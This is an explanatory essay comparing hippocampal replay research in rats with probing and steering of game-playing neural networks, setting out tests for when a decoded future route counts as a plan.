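# When a decoded future path in an AI agent counts as a plan: criteria from hippocampal replay research

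## What is a decoded future path, and why might it not be a plan?

Neural decoding means estimating what recorded neural activity represents. Neuroscientists use it to work out a rat's position from the firing of cells in its hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory and navigation. Sometimes they recover a path through places where the rat might go next. Similarly, machine learning researchers can take the internal activations of an artificial neural network that plays chess or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and recover moves that the network has not made yet. Here, a *decoded route* is any such sequence of future positions or actions that an observer reads out of neural or network activity.

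It is tempting to call a decoded route a plan. But successful decoding only establishes that the activity carries information about the future, and quite different arrangements inside an agent would give an observer the same route. A small maze makes this concrete. It is a ring of sixteen squares around the edge of a five-by-five grid, with wall in the middle:

```
.  T  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
.  #  #  #  .
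.  #  #  #  .
A  .  .  .  .
```

In the diagram, A is the agent and T is the target. The short corridor runs up the left side and reaches the target in five steps. The long corridor runs along the bottom, up the right side and back along the top, and takes eleven. The experimenter can move the target. If the target is in the bottom right corner, the agent needs four steps if it starts down the long corridor and twelve if it goes the other way. Suppose the target is where the diagram shows it, observers decode the route "up, up, up, up, right" before the agent has moved, and the agent then takes exactly that route.

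One explanation is that the agent planned. It represented the squares on the left as a possible course of action, predicted that this course would reach the target, and went up for that reason.

Another possible explanation for a decodable path is that the agent has a *cached policy*, a learned mapping from situation to action that it uses without considering future steps. For example, an agent trained with the target always in one place can learn little more than "in the left column, go up." If the policy is fixed and the maze is deterministic, the agent's current square determines the rest of its route. A decoder trained on enough past runs will therefore learn to predict the route from the agent's representation of its current square, even though the agent doesn't represent the route itself.

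The agent may also compute a prediction that doesn't affect its actions. Many game-playing networks have one output that picks actions and another that estimates future reward, and the estimate is used only in training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban network with this layout. A representation of the agent's future path would plausibly help the reward estimate. If only that output used it, the activations would contain the route, but the route would have no influence on where the agent went after training.

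### Place cells, replay and theta sequences

Researchers who study the hippocampus have been arguing about a version of this problem for decades. Their data come from place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, so a rat's place cells fire one after another as it runs down a track, and an observer can tell fairly accurately where the rat is from which cells are active at any moment.

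When the rat stops, the same cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path, which is called replay. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reports that a typical replay event lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and is roughly twenty times faster than the run it depicts. Most replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of fast oscillation (140 to 250 cycles a second) in the electrical field of the hippocampus. Ripples occur in sleep, and also when a waking animal stops to eat or groom, or hesitates at a junction.

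Many methods for detecting replay begin by looking for ripples or for bursts of firing across the whole population of cells, but replay can occur without either. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, dropped that requirement and searched the pauses of three rats for stretches of at least 100 milliseconds in which the decoded position moved smoothly. They found that about 20% of replays came with neither a ripple nor a burst. This complicates experiments that try to block replay, which usually do so by interrupting ripples.

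The word "replay" suggests a recording of past events, and early results fitted that. Cells that fired together while rats explored a platform fired together again in the sleep that followed, but had not done so in the sleep before. Later results fit less well, because replay can also run backwards. Place cells on a narrow track usually respond to only one direction of travel, so a backward replay has a firing order that never occurs while the rat is running. Replay can also depict an enclosure the rat has left, or join stretches of maze the rat has only travelled separately. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, concedes that the term does not capture this range and keeps it only for consistency with the older literature. He also allows that some replay may be a by-product of how groups of cells were already wired together.

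That last possibility has some support from "preplay", in which sequences recorded before a rat has seen an environment later turn out to match paths through it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe preplay as controversial and possibly a product of faulty statistical assumptions. But *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* reports that random clustering in a network is enough to produce the effect. If that is right, a decoded path can be orderly without any memory of the place or purpose in going there.

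Theta sequences are distinct from replay and occur during movement. While a rat runs, its hippocampal field oscillates at 6 to 12 cycles a second (the theta rhythm). Within each cycle, place cells fire in a sequence, or sweep, that represents locations from at or just behind the animal to ahead of it. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) identified 137,651 of these sweeps in five rats. Researchers have proposed both replay and theta sequences as ways a rat might look ahead before choosing, but they have not settled how the two differ in function, so evidence about theta sequences may not apply to replay.

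### Reading a position out of spikes

For both kinds of sequence, the standard tool is a Bayesian position decoder. Experimenters first measure how fast each cell fires at each location while the animal runs about. Then they take a short window of activity and calculate how probable each location is, given the spikes in that window:

$$P(x\mid s)=C\,P(x)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i(x)^{s_i}\right)\exp\left(-\tau\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(x)\right)$$

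Here $x$ is a location, $s$ is the set of spike counts in the window, and $s_i$ is the number of spikes from cell $i$. There are $N$ cells, and the window lasts $\tau$ seconds. $r_i(x)$ is the rate, in spikes per second, at which cell $i$ fires when the animal is at $x$. $P(x)$ is the prior, the probability of each location before considering the spikes. For replay, experimenters commonly make the prior equal everywhere so that the decoder is not biased towards the places where the rat spends most of its time. $C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all the locations add up to 1.

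The formula applies Bayes' rule and assumes that the cells fire independently of one another once the location is fixed, and that each cell's spike count follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau r_i(x)$. The remaining Poisson factors do not depend on $x$, so they go into $C$.

For example, suppose one cell fires at 20 spikes a second in the short corridor of the maze and at 1 a second in the long corridor, and a second cell does the reverse. In a window of 20 milliseconds, the first cell fires twice and the second does not fire. The exponential term is the same for both corridors, so it cancels, and the odds are $20^2$ to $1^2$, or 400 to 1, in favor of the short corridor. Silence is much weaker evidence. If a single cell that fires at 20 spikes a second in one place and 1 a second in another is silent for 20 milliseconds, the odds of the first place fall only to about 0.7 times their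 previous value. This is one reason experimenters want to record from a hundred cells or more.

A rat's position changes slowly while it runs, but replay crosses a whole track in a fraction of a second, so decoding replay requires a shorter time window. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues give about 10 milliseconds as typical. Widloski and Foster used overlapping windows of 80 milliseconds, each starting 5 milliseconds after the last. Neighbouring windows therefore share most of their spikes, which makes the decoded path look smoother than it otherwise would, though one of the study's main analyses gave much the same result with separate windows of 20 milliseconds.

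Because the decoder's probabilities must add up to 1, even random spikes yield a most likely location in every time window, and a string of such locations will sometimes look like a path. To guard against this, experimenters reassign the spikes to the wrong cells a hundred times or more, decode each shuffled version, and keep the original event only if it traces a more continuous path than nearly all of the shuffled ones. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that this shuffle is probably too lenient, because it destroys structure that real spike trains have. Passing this test shows only that an event is more path-like than chance, not that the rat does anything with the path.

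Position can also be decoded from brain areas that are not specialized for navigation. *Mouse Visual Cortex Is Modulated by Distance Traveled and by Theta Oscillations* applied the same formula to neurons in the hippocampus and the visual cortex, and decoded the animal's position from both.

### Probes and interventions in networks

The counterpart of the decoder for an artificial network is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations. In its linear form it computes a score for each possible answer,

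$$\ell_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the vector of activations, $w_k$ is a vector of weights that the probe has learned for class $k$, and the score $\ell_k$ is the sum of their products, entry by entry. The class with the highest score is the probe's answer. Bush and colleagues put a probe of this kind on each square of the Sokoban board. It takes the 32 activations at that square and chooses among five classes: the agent will next step onto this square from above, from below, from the left or from the right, or it will never step onto it again. That makes 160 weights in all. Do the same for each square of the maze, draw the answers as arrows, and the arrows form a decoded route.

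The Bayesian decoder used with rats is fitted only to which cells fire at the rat's *present* location, not to where the rat goes next, even though it sometimes returns locations ahead of the rat. Bush and colleagues, however, trained their probe on labels taken from what the agent went on to do in the rest of the episode. The probe itself can therefore learn how present situations lead to future moves, which is the cached-policy worry.

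Keeping the probe small and linear helps, but the probe can still produce a route that its input does not contain. In the maze with a fixed target, suppose the input is sixteen numbers, with a 1 for the agent's square and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe can assign any answer to each square, so it will recover the full route of a cached-policy agent without error, even though the input contains no route. Bush and colleagues address this with an *observation baseline*, the same probe trained on the raw input instead of the activations. If the baseline does as well, the activations have added nothing. If the activations do much better, the network has probably computed something about the future that is not plain in the input.

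Even then, the network may not use the route. To find out, researchers have to interfere with the network, which they can do in a few ways.

*Ablation* means removing or zeroing part of the activity and seeing what fails without it. It is simple but blunt, since the missing part may have served several purposes. *Activation patching* replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input. In the maze, researchers would record the activations with the target at the top, run the agent again with the target in the bottom right corner, and paste in a single recorded value. If the agent now heads up the left side, that activation matters to the choice. The pasted value is at least one that the network actually produces, although it may not fit with the other activations in the new run.

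*Steering* goes further and adds a chosen vector to the activations, so that the network represents something that the experimenter picked. Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weight vector at the square in question:

$$g' \leftarrow g + w_k$$

If an agent relies on these representations, it should take the long corridor when we add the vector for "never" along the short corridor and the vector for "right" at the entrance to the long one. If it still goes up the left side, either the decoded route does not affect its behaviour or the added vectors were too weak.

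Experimenters can approximate ablation in rats by using electrical stimulation to cut ripples short, but they have much less control over which path the hippocampus represents. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues ask for technologies that can identify and perturb activity patterns more precisely.

### What counts as planning, and four tests for it

Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that would apply to a network with no explicit model of its world. They define plans as sequences of possible future actions, and say an agent plans when it forms these sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This report therefore calls a represented sequence of possible future actions a *plan* only if the agent evaluates it by its predicted consequences and uses it to choose what to do.

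They present this as close to usage in neuroscience and cite *Planning in the brain* (Mattar and Lengyel, 2022), which defines planning as the selection of actions by "the desirability of their outcomes". That definition is a little looser, since it would also cover choosing a single action with no sequence involved. In cognitive science, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes the main framework as search through a tree of possible decisions, which clearly meets all three conditions.

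The definition covers only planning that happens while the agent is making a decision. Bush and colleagues exclude "background planning", in which an agent uses a model of the world during training to improve its habits. Replay could therefore be useful without containing a plan in this sense. A rat whose hippocampus replays yesterday's maze during sleep may choose better tomorrow, and *The hippocampus as a generative model* suggests that replay of paths the animal never took may train an internal model instead of dictating the next choice. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* proposes a different explanation, based on memory.

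A route generated by a fixed policy can still be a plan. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* likens forward replay to a policy rollout, in which an agent simulates following its own policy from its current state to see where it leads. The paper hypothesizes that a replay should affect behaviour differently depending on whether it ends somewhere good or bad. An agent that worked this way would satisfy the definition, but the cached-policy agent in the maze does not, because it never runs its policy forward before it moves.

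Of the three conditions, evaluation is the hardest to observe directly. A route on its own carries no mark of having been compared with anything. What researchers can do is check for the effects that a plan ought to have, and the demands that replay researchers have made of their own claims come down to four tests:

1. The decoded route predicts what the agent does later.
2. When the goal moves and all else stays fixed, the decoded route and the behaviour change to match (the *goal shift test*).
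3. The agent needs the route in order to succeed, so that removing it does damage.
4. A *reader*, meaning a downstream brain area or network component, takes the route as input and turns it into a choice.

This list is a synthesis of criteria from papers that usually address only one or two of them, and no replay paper presents all four as a standard. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues, for instance, reason that replay should predict accurate behaviour if it serves planning, and separately note that the mechanism connecting replay to behaviour is unclear.

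The maze example shows why one test is not enough. The cached-policy agent passes the first test, but if researchers move its target to the bottom right corner, it still goes up the left side, and its decoded route does the same. An agent with an unused prediction could pass this second test. Its decoded route might change to lead to the new target, and its behaviour might change too, if another part of the network makes the choice. Researchers can tell that the route was not guiding this agent only if they delete the route and the agent still goes to the target as before.

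## Does the decoded route predict what the agent does next?

To pass the first test, a decoded route has to match what the agent goes on to do. But rats and networks repeat themselves, so a match can be ambiguous. If a rat has just run up the left arm of a maze and is about to do so again, a replay of the left arm matches both trips, and an observer can't tell from the match whether the rat is remembering or planning. The Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) gives the example of small children who always hide in the same places. A parent who thinks of the space behind the door could be remembering the last game or deciding where to look in this one.

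Two experiments on rats dealt with this problem in different ways and reached opposite conclusions.

### Sequences that lead to a remembered goal

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) trained four rats in a square arena two metres wide, with 36 identical wells in the floor. The rats alternated between searching for chocolate milk in a well the experimenters had picked at random and collecting it from a "home" well that stayed the same for the whole session. Nothing visible or audible marked the full well, but the rats took shorter and quicker routes to the home well than to the random ones, so they evidently remembered where it was.

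Each day the experimenters chose a home well that had never been home before. In the first 19 trials of a day, they also used no random well twice, so every trip home had a new combination of start and goal, and the rat could not simply repeat a practised route.

Pfeiffer and Foster recorded between 103 and 250 cells at a time and decoded position while the rats paused. Over eight sessions they found 2,028 sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. To compare a sequence with the rat's actual path, they drew circles around the rat, starting at a radius of 15 centimetres and growing by 2 centimetres at a time. On each circle they marked where the decoded route first crossed it and where the rat's path first crossed it, and calculated the angle between the two points:

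$$\theta(r)=\frac{s(r)}{r}$$

Here $r$ is the radius of the circle and $s(r)$ is the length of the shorter arc between the crossings. An angle of zero means the decoded route points exactly where the rat went. The researchers followed the rat's future path for 10 seconds or 50 centimetres, whichever covered more of the path, and did the same for the path by which it had arrived. To estimate the chance level, they moved 2,000 randomly chosen sequences to the rat's position and measured the angles for those.

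When a sequence began away from the home well, the angles clustered around zero for the path the rat was about to take and spread much more widely for the path it had just taken. This was also true in the first 19 trials. Sequences that began at the home well matched the upcoming path less closely, as a planning account would predict, because the rat did not yet know where its next reward was.

The rats sometimes went elsewhere when they could have gone home. Before those trips, the decoded routes still matched the upcoming path, and the home well appeared in them less. The direction the rat was facing does not fully explain the decoded routes. During these pauses, the rats showed no tendency to face the home well or their upcoming path, and the routes matched the path better than they matched the rat's heading.

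This is good evidence that sequence and path are related, but the strength of the relation is less clear. The p-value for the comparison of future and past in the first 19 trials is about $2\times10^{-10}$. With this many events, a p-value that small makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure how often a single sequence could be used to predict a rat's next trip.

A later finding also weakens the comparison with the past path. *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay* (Mallory, Widloski and Foster, 2025) reports that after a rat stops moving, its replays tend not to depict the path it has just taken. If this happens for reasons unrelated to planning, decoded routes will resemble the future path more than the past one whenever the rat also leaves in a new direction, whether or not they affect where it goes. The clustering around zero is harder to explain this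 way, because a rat in the middle of an open arena has many new directions to choose from.

### A maze where the last choice and the next one differ

In 2021, Gillespie et al. published an experiment designed to separate past from future more thoroughly. Their maze had a central box and eight arms, and at any time only one arm, the goal, gave a large reward. Four rats first searched for the goal arm, then returned to it trial after trial. Once a rat had collected a set number of rewards there (between 4 and 15), the goal moved to another arm without a signal. The rat discovered the change when it reached the old goal and got nothing, and it began to search again.

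The maze's eight arms matter for the prediction test because the arm the rat last visited, the arm it would visit next and the former goal arm could all be different, and a random replay had only a one in eight chance of matching any given one. While searching, rats mostly chose a different arm each time, so the last choice and the next one often differed. Before every choice, the rat had to keep its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time for replay. The apparatus picked the port at random, so the rat could not rely on one fixed sequence of movements.

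Gillespie et al. then took the search trials on which the arm the rat had just visited, the arm it visited next and the previous goal were three different arms, and counted which arms the rats replayed before choosing. If replay were a plan for the next trip, it should favor the next arm, but only two of the four rats favored that arm, and only slightly. All four favored the previous goal, which accounted for roughly 20% of replays of distant parts of the maze, against the 12.5% expected from random choice among the eight arms. Rats replayed the arm they had just visited less often than chance. Among arms that had never been the goal in that session, they replayed those last visited more than five trials earlier more often than those visited in the last one or two trials.

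The result was much the same once the rats had found the goal and were returning to it reliably, so the lack of a plan to replay during the search can't fully explain it. Replay of the current goal became clearly more common only after the rat had collected five or more rewards there. After the goal moved, rats stopped visiting the old one within a few trials but kept replaying it more than other arms through the next two complete rounds of searching and returning.

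Gillespie et al. ran the most direct test, comparing replays with choices on individual trials. Rats replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial on average, so on many trials they did not replay it at all. Gillespie et al. also fitted a statistical model to distinguish correct trials from mistakes using the number of replays of the next arm, the last arm, the current goal and the previous goal, but it performed at or close to chance. Rats were no more or less likely to visit the previous goal after replaying it.

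In two rats, replay of the upcoming arm was more common before mistakes than before correct choices, which Gillespie et al. count against planning. This evidence is ambiguous because the "upcoming arm" is the arm the rat actually went to. On a mistake, that is the wrong arm, and a rat that planned a wrong trip might well replay it first. The difference could also arise because rats replay recently visited arms less, and on a correct trial the rat usually returns to the arm it has just visited. The data on replay of the current goal avoid this ambiguity. If replay guides the rat to the goal, replay of the goal should be less common before the rat goes somewhere else, but it was not reliably less common in any rat.

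### Can the planning account survive?

Gillespie et al. suggest that past reward may explain the earlier result. In the open arena, the home well was both the rat's destination and the place that had rewarded it most reliably. Their own rats replayed a place more once it had rewarded them several times, and the arena rats would have passed five rewards at the home well early in each session. The 19 trials with new combinations of start and goal do not rule out this explanation, because the goal was the same on all of them.

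Reward history does not so easily explain the decoded routes on trips when Pfeiffer and Foster's rats went somewhere other than home, because those routes matched the rats' paths away from the most rewarded place. These trips seem to be the strongest part of the 2013 result, and any explanation based only on memory has to account for them.

The wider literature has moved towards explaining replay by its role in memory. In 2018, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found support for a role for replay in both memory and decision making. *Awake replay: off the clock but on the job* (2025), which reviews existing data, finds "only marginal evidence" that awake replay in rodents guides decisions as they are made. It proposes that awake replay instead trains other brain areas for later behaviour, and tags memories so that sleep can consolidate the important ones first.

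One possible defense of replay's role in decisions is that it affects choices only while an animal is revising what it knows. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, experimenters changed the sizes of two rewards, and some rats took until the third day to prefer the newly larger one. Replay predicted individual choices on the second day, just before the preference switched, but not on the first, when the rats had encountered the new rewards but not yet adjusted. Gillespie et al. tested rats that already knew the task well, though those rats had to keep finding new goals. The comparison of the two days is based on four rats, and the link between replay and updating is a correlation.

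Defenders can also argue that an eight-arm maze doesn't require much planning, because the way to an arm is obvious once the rat has picked it. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After feedback on the choice, when no action was imminent, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. So the same brain could use replay for planning at one moment and for memory at another. This only partly fits the two rat experiments, because Gillespie et al. found the memory-like pattern before the choice, when Wimmer and colleagues found signs of planning.

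A third answer is that replay presents options and another brain area picks one. In that case, a replayed route could be part of planning even if the rat rejects it. Gillespie et al. reply that in too many trials the replays did not include the arm the rat chose, and that they know of no evidence that other areas sort useful replays from the rest. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, which otherwise favors a memory explanation, allows that decision systems could sometimes use the replays that memory processes produce.

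On balance, Gillespie et al. provide the better test of whether replay predicts a choice, because their design separates more of the alternatives and they report results for each rat. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that awake replay generally specifies the next trip, but it doesn't rule out that some replays do so in some tasks.

### What a prediction test needs

Each side's objections show anyone testing a network what a convincing result would have to include.

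Each decoded route has to be compared with the agent's choice on that same trial. Suppose an agent gets better at reaching a goal over a session, and its decoded routes also lead to that goal more often. The two averages rise together even if the route on any given trial has no relation to the choice.

The agent's past and future routes also have to differ on enough trials to tell which one the decoded route matches. The future route must also differ often enough from other routes that usually coincide with it, such as the route to the place that has given the most reward. Some trials should combine starts and goals in ways the agent has not encountered, because otherwise it could simply use a stored route. With a new combination, it has to at least assemble the route from parts.

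Finally, experimenters need to specify in advance what the route predicts and how far ahead. Pfeiffer and Foster used the next 10 seconds or 50 centimetres, and Gillespie et al. used the next arm. Without such a limit, a decoded route that doesn't match the current trip can always be matched to a later one. Experimenters also need to specify whether the agent is expected to take the route or avoid it. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, one rat produced two replays of running up a shock arm just before it chose the safe arm instead. Both replays were wrong if replay shows where the rat will go, but right if it serves as a warning. Replay as a whole in that study showed no bias towards the safe arms or the shock arms.

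In a network, the decoded route has to predict moves beyond the next one. The network must represent its next move somewhere in order to output it, so a probe that decodes only that move has not found a route. Studies should therefore report accuracy separately for each number of steps ahead.

This example uses the ring maze and invented numbers to show how these requirements can change a result. An agent makes 200 trips, each with a new combination of start and target, and goes either clockwise or anticlockwise round the ring. Observers decode a route before each trip and check whether it correctly predicts the agent's direction. On 120 trips the agent takes the shorter way and keeps the direction of its previous trip. On 60 it takes the shorter way but reverses direction. On the other 20 it mistakenly takes the longer way and also reverses direction. The table gives the number of correct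 predictions for three kinds of decoded route.

| What the decoded route shows | Same direction as last trip (120) | Reversed, shorter way (60) | Reversed, longer way (20) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The direction of the last trip | 120 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| The shorter way to the target | 120 | 60 | 0 | 90% |
| The agent's next trip, with 10% errors | 108 | 54 | 18 | 90% |

A decoded route that only repeats the past is right 60% of the time, which can look like a modest success unless someone checks the reversals. A route that always shows the correct answer does exactly as well overall as one that follows what the agent is about to do, and the two differ only when the agent makes a mistake. If the decoded route shows the shorter way while the agent sets off on the longer one, either the agent has ignored the route or something went wrong between the route and the action. Researchers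 who test only on problems that the agent solves would miss these cases.

### Fitting a decoder to the present or to the future

Hippocampal decoders have an advantage over most network probes here because researchers fit the decoders to the animal's present position, not its later path. Pfeiffer and Foster fitted theirs using only periods when the rat was moving faster than 5 centimetres a second, then applied it to pauses. When the decoded positions led to the home well and the rat then ran there, the match was a finding about the neural activity, not a result of fitting the decoder to later paths. Gillespie et al. also fitted their decoder to data from movement, then separately compared the replayed arms with the rat's choices.

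When a probe is trained to predict the agent's later behaviour, its accuracy already measures how well the decoded route matches what the agent does next. Testing the probe on new mazes guards against memorized answers, but the probe may still have learned a general habit of the agent. If an agent nearly always continues in the direction it is facing, a probe that can decode that direction from the activations will predict the agent's path well. The reversals in the table would reveal whether the probe relies on such a habit.

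One could copy the neuroscientists by fitting a probe to the network's current position, then looking for activity that the probe decodes as a different position. But this relies on the network using the same code for being at a square and for planning to be there. Place cells fire for both, which is what makes replay decodable. A network might use different activations for its present square and for the squares on its route, and a probe fitted to the present would then miss a good plan. A negative result from this method would therefore mean little, although a positive one would be impressive.

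That leaves researchers with probes trained on the future, and with the observation baseline as the main check on them.

### Why the activations can't contain more than the input

It is natural to describe a probe that beats the observation baseline as having found extra information in the network. In a feedforward network, one that computes its activations from the current input alone, this can't be right. The activations are a function of the input. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, computing a function of some data cannot increase the information it carries about anything else:

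$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $t(X)$ is the activations, $Y$ is the future route and $I$ is mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the agent and the maze are both deterministic, the input fixes the entire route, so anyone with a copy of the network could find the route by running it forward.

What the network can do is make the information easier to get at. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It carries all the information that the decrypted text does, for a reader with unlimited computing power, but for anyone else decryption makes a great deal of difference. They measure information relative to a restricted set of predictors $\mathcal V$, such as all linear probes. First they define the uncertainty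 that remains after the best predictor in the set has seen $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to the true answer $y$ when it sees the input $x$. The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages over cases, and $\inf$ takes the lowest average that any predictor in the set can reach or approach. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing no input, written $\varnothing$:

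$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

This quantity is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when a network processes its input. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to word embeddings, which are easier to learn from than raw word sequences even though they contain no new information.

The ring maze gives an extreme case. With the target fixed, the previous section's baseline recovered the route perfectly from sixteen numbers marking the agent's square. Now suppose the target can move too, and sixteen more numbers mark its square. Of the 240 combinations of start and target, 16 are excluded because the two ways round are equally long. Suppose the other 224 occur equally often and the agent always takes the shorter way, and let $Y$ be its direction. Clockwise and anticlockwise are equally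 common, so the uncertainty about $Y$ without any input is 1 bit. The input determines $Y$ completely, so it contains 1 bit of information about $Y$ in the ordinary sense.

A linear probe on this input adds a weight for the agent's square to a weight for the target's square, and a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. For any agent square, seven targets require going clockwise and seven anticlockwise, and the starting squares for any target split the same way. Neither square on its own favours a direction, so the best logistic probe always outputs 50%, and the information in the input that is usable to a linear probe is exactly zero.

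Now suppose, again with an invented number, that a linear probe on the network's activations gives a 90% probability to one direction on every trip and is right 90% of the time. Its remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\ \text{bits}$$

so the activations hold about 0.53 bits of usable information. The probe beats the baseline by 0.53 bits even though the activations contain no information about the direction that was not already in the input. The network has combined the agent's square with the target's square, and the probe could not do that for itself.

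The result depends a good deal on the choice of probe and score. If the squares are numbered 1 to 16 clockwise, guessing "clockwise" whenever the target has the higher number is right for 168 of the 224 combinations, or 75%. This rule is also linear in the input, but the logistic probe cannot benefit from it because the rule fails where the two numbers are furthest apart, which is where such a probe would be most confident. So a baseline can do badly on one measure and fairly well on another. If researchers replace the linear probe with a network large enough to compute the shorter direction, the baseline reaches the full 1 bit and the activations no longer have an advantage. A claim that a probe beat its baseline has a definite meaning only if it specifies the kind of probe.

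Researchers can also give a probe the input and the activations together and measure how much the activations add. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this usable conditional information. It is a fairer measure when some parts of the route are easy to read from the input and others from the activations.

Some of the advantage may not reflect anything the network has learned. A layer with random weights also mixes the agent's square with the target's, and a linear probe can often use that mixture. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the 0.53 bits comes from training.

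Recurrent networks, which carry activations over from one step to the next, need a stricter baseline. In the 16 combinations left out above, both ways round are eight steps long, so the current input does not favour either direction. But the network may have selected a direction a few steps earlier and stored it in its activations, which would then contain information about the route that the current input lacks. The baseline therefore needs the earlier inputs as well, to test whether the route is easier to decode from the activations than from the network's inputs.

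## Does the decoded route change when the goal or the terrain changes?

A decoded route can match an agent's behaviour on every trip just because neither changes. One way to test whether the route is a plan is to move the reward or the walls. If it is a plan, it should then lead to the goal's current location by a path the agent can take. Experimenters have tried this on rats by moving barriers, changing what the rat wanted and moving the goal, with conflicting results.

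### Moving the barriers

Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, used a square arena 90 centimetres wide with nine wells in the floor. Much as in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, rats alternated between trips to a home well, fixed within each session, and trips to other wells. The study added six barriers that fitted into any six of twelve slots, which allows 924 layouts and 8,316 combinations of layout and home well. No rat had more than 94 sessions, and before each one the experimenters moved the home well and set up a layout new to the rat. The barriers were made of thin transparent rods, so the available paths changed while the room looked and smelled almost the same.

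To measure whether replays avoided crossing the barriers, Widloski and Foster cut each replay into short steps. A step scored high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it ran across one. They averaged the scores for each session, then calculated what the same replays would have scored under each of the other 923 layouts. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the score was higher under the real layout than under at least 95% of the alternatives. Chance would produce one or two such sessions. Replays that began at a random well ended at the home well more often than at other wells, and the rat was more likely to go to the home well after a replay that ended there.

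The decoded routes seem to have changed because the cells fired in a different order, not because the place fields used by the decoder had moved. When the researchers compared the whole population's firing at each location across neighbouring sessions, 87% of the comparisons were stable (58% for the maps of individual cells). Decoding a session with place fields from a neighbouring session also gave largely the same replays.

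How experimenters select replays could cause a similar artefact. In a later study, Widloski and Foster found that ripples accompany replay only in certain regions of the depicted space, and that these regions adapt when barriers change. Experimenters who look for replay only during ripples might therefore sample different routes after a barrier moves, even if replay as a whole has not changed. The 2022 experiment avoided this by selecting events in which the decoded position moved smoothly.

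Some replays went straight through barriers. Widloski and Foster reproduced these crossings in a simulated network by mixing connections learned under the old and new layouts. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* reports that resting rats also replayed a detour after the detour sessions had ended, even when they could no longer reach that part of the maze. So replay can adapt to a new layout and still partly reflect the old one.

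It is less clear that the rerouting amounts to planning. The rats ran around the new barriers for at least half an hour per session. Replay adapted quickly, but the researchers measured this in six-minute windows, long enough for several trips. The rats could have learned from those trips which places were still connected, and replay could reflect this knowledge without any comparison of routes.

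*A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* points out that older models of replay connect place cells according to the straight-line distance between their fields. Such a model strongly links cells on opposite sides of a thin wall, so its replays would tend to cross the wall. Replays that respect barriers therefore depend on more than straight-line distance. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, replays never cross a barrier because the simulated agent receives the new barrier information whenever the layout changes. Respecting barriers thus requires up-to-date knowledge of the terrain, which a planner needs but other systems can have too.

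### Changing what the rat wants

In 2019, Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer changed rats' goal but kept the maze the same. The maze was T-shaped, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. They restricted the rats' food on some days and their water on others. Four rats ran 19 sessions in total and tended to choose whichever reward they had been deprived of.

Replay shifted the other way, with hungry rats replaying the water arm more and thirsty rats replaying the food arm more. The shift appeared both when the researchers decoded each ripple as a single snapshot, asking only whether it favored left or right, and when they looked for ordered sequences. Raw sequence counts shifted the same way in every rat. The shift was not statistically significant for forward or backward sequences alone, so the evidence about routes in a particular order is weaker than the evidence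 about which arm the rats replayed.

The bias was already present while the rats rested before the day's first trial. In 13 of the 15 times that the restriction changed between sessions, replay during this rest shifted in the opposite direction to the rat's choices.

Recent experience can't easily explain this. If replay copied what the rat had just done, it would have drifted towards the preferred arm over the session, and it didn't. Because the restrictions alternated, a delayed copy of the previous day's running would favor the arm that was in fact replayed more. But then an unusually one-sided day should have led to an unusually strong bias the next day, and Carey et al. found no such relation. Planning for the next day, when the rats would want the other reward, could account for replay after the session but not before it. The bias before the session did predict how one-sided the rat's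 choices would be that day, which suggests that hunger and thirst affect replay directly.

This is the cleanest goal change of the three because the walls and both rewards stayed where they were. It also shows why a test has to specify how the decoded route should change. An experimenter who checked only whether replay responded to the new goal would have to count this as a success, even though replay favored the arm the rats didn't want. In Gillespie et al., rats similarly kept replaying a goal after it had moved. The defense that simple mazes require little planning can't explain a consistent bias in the wrong direction.

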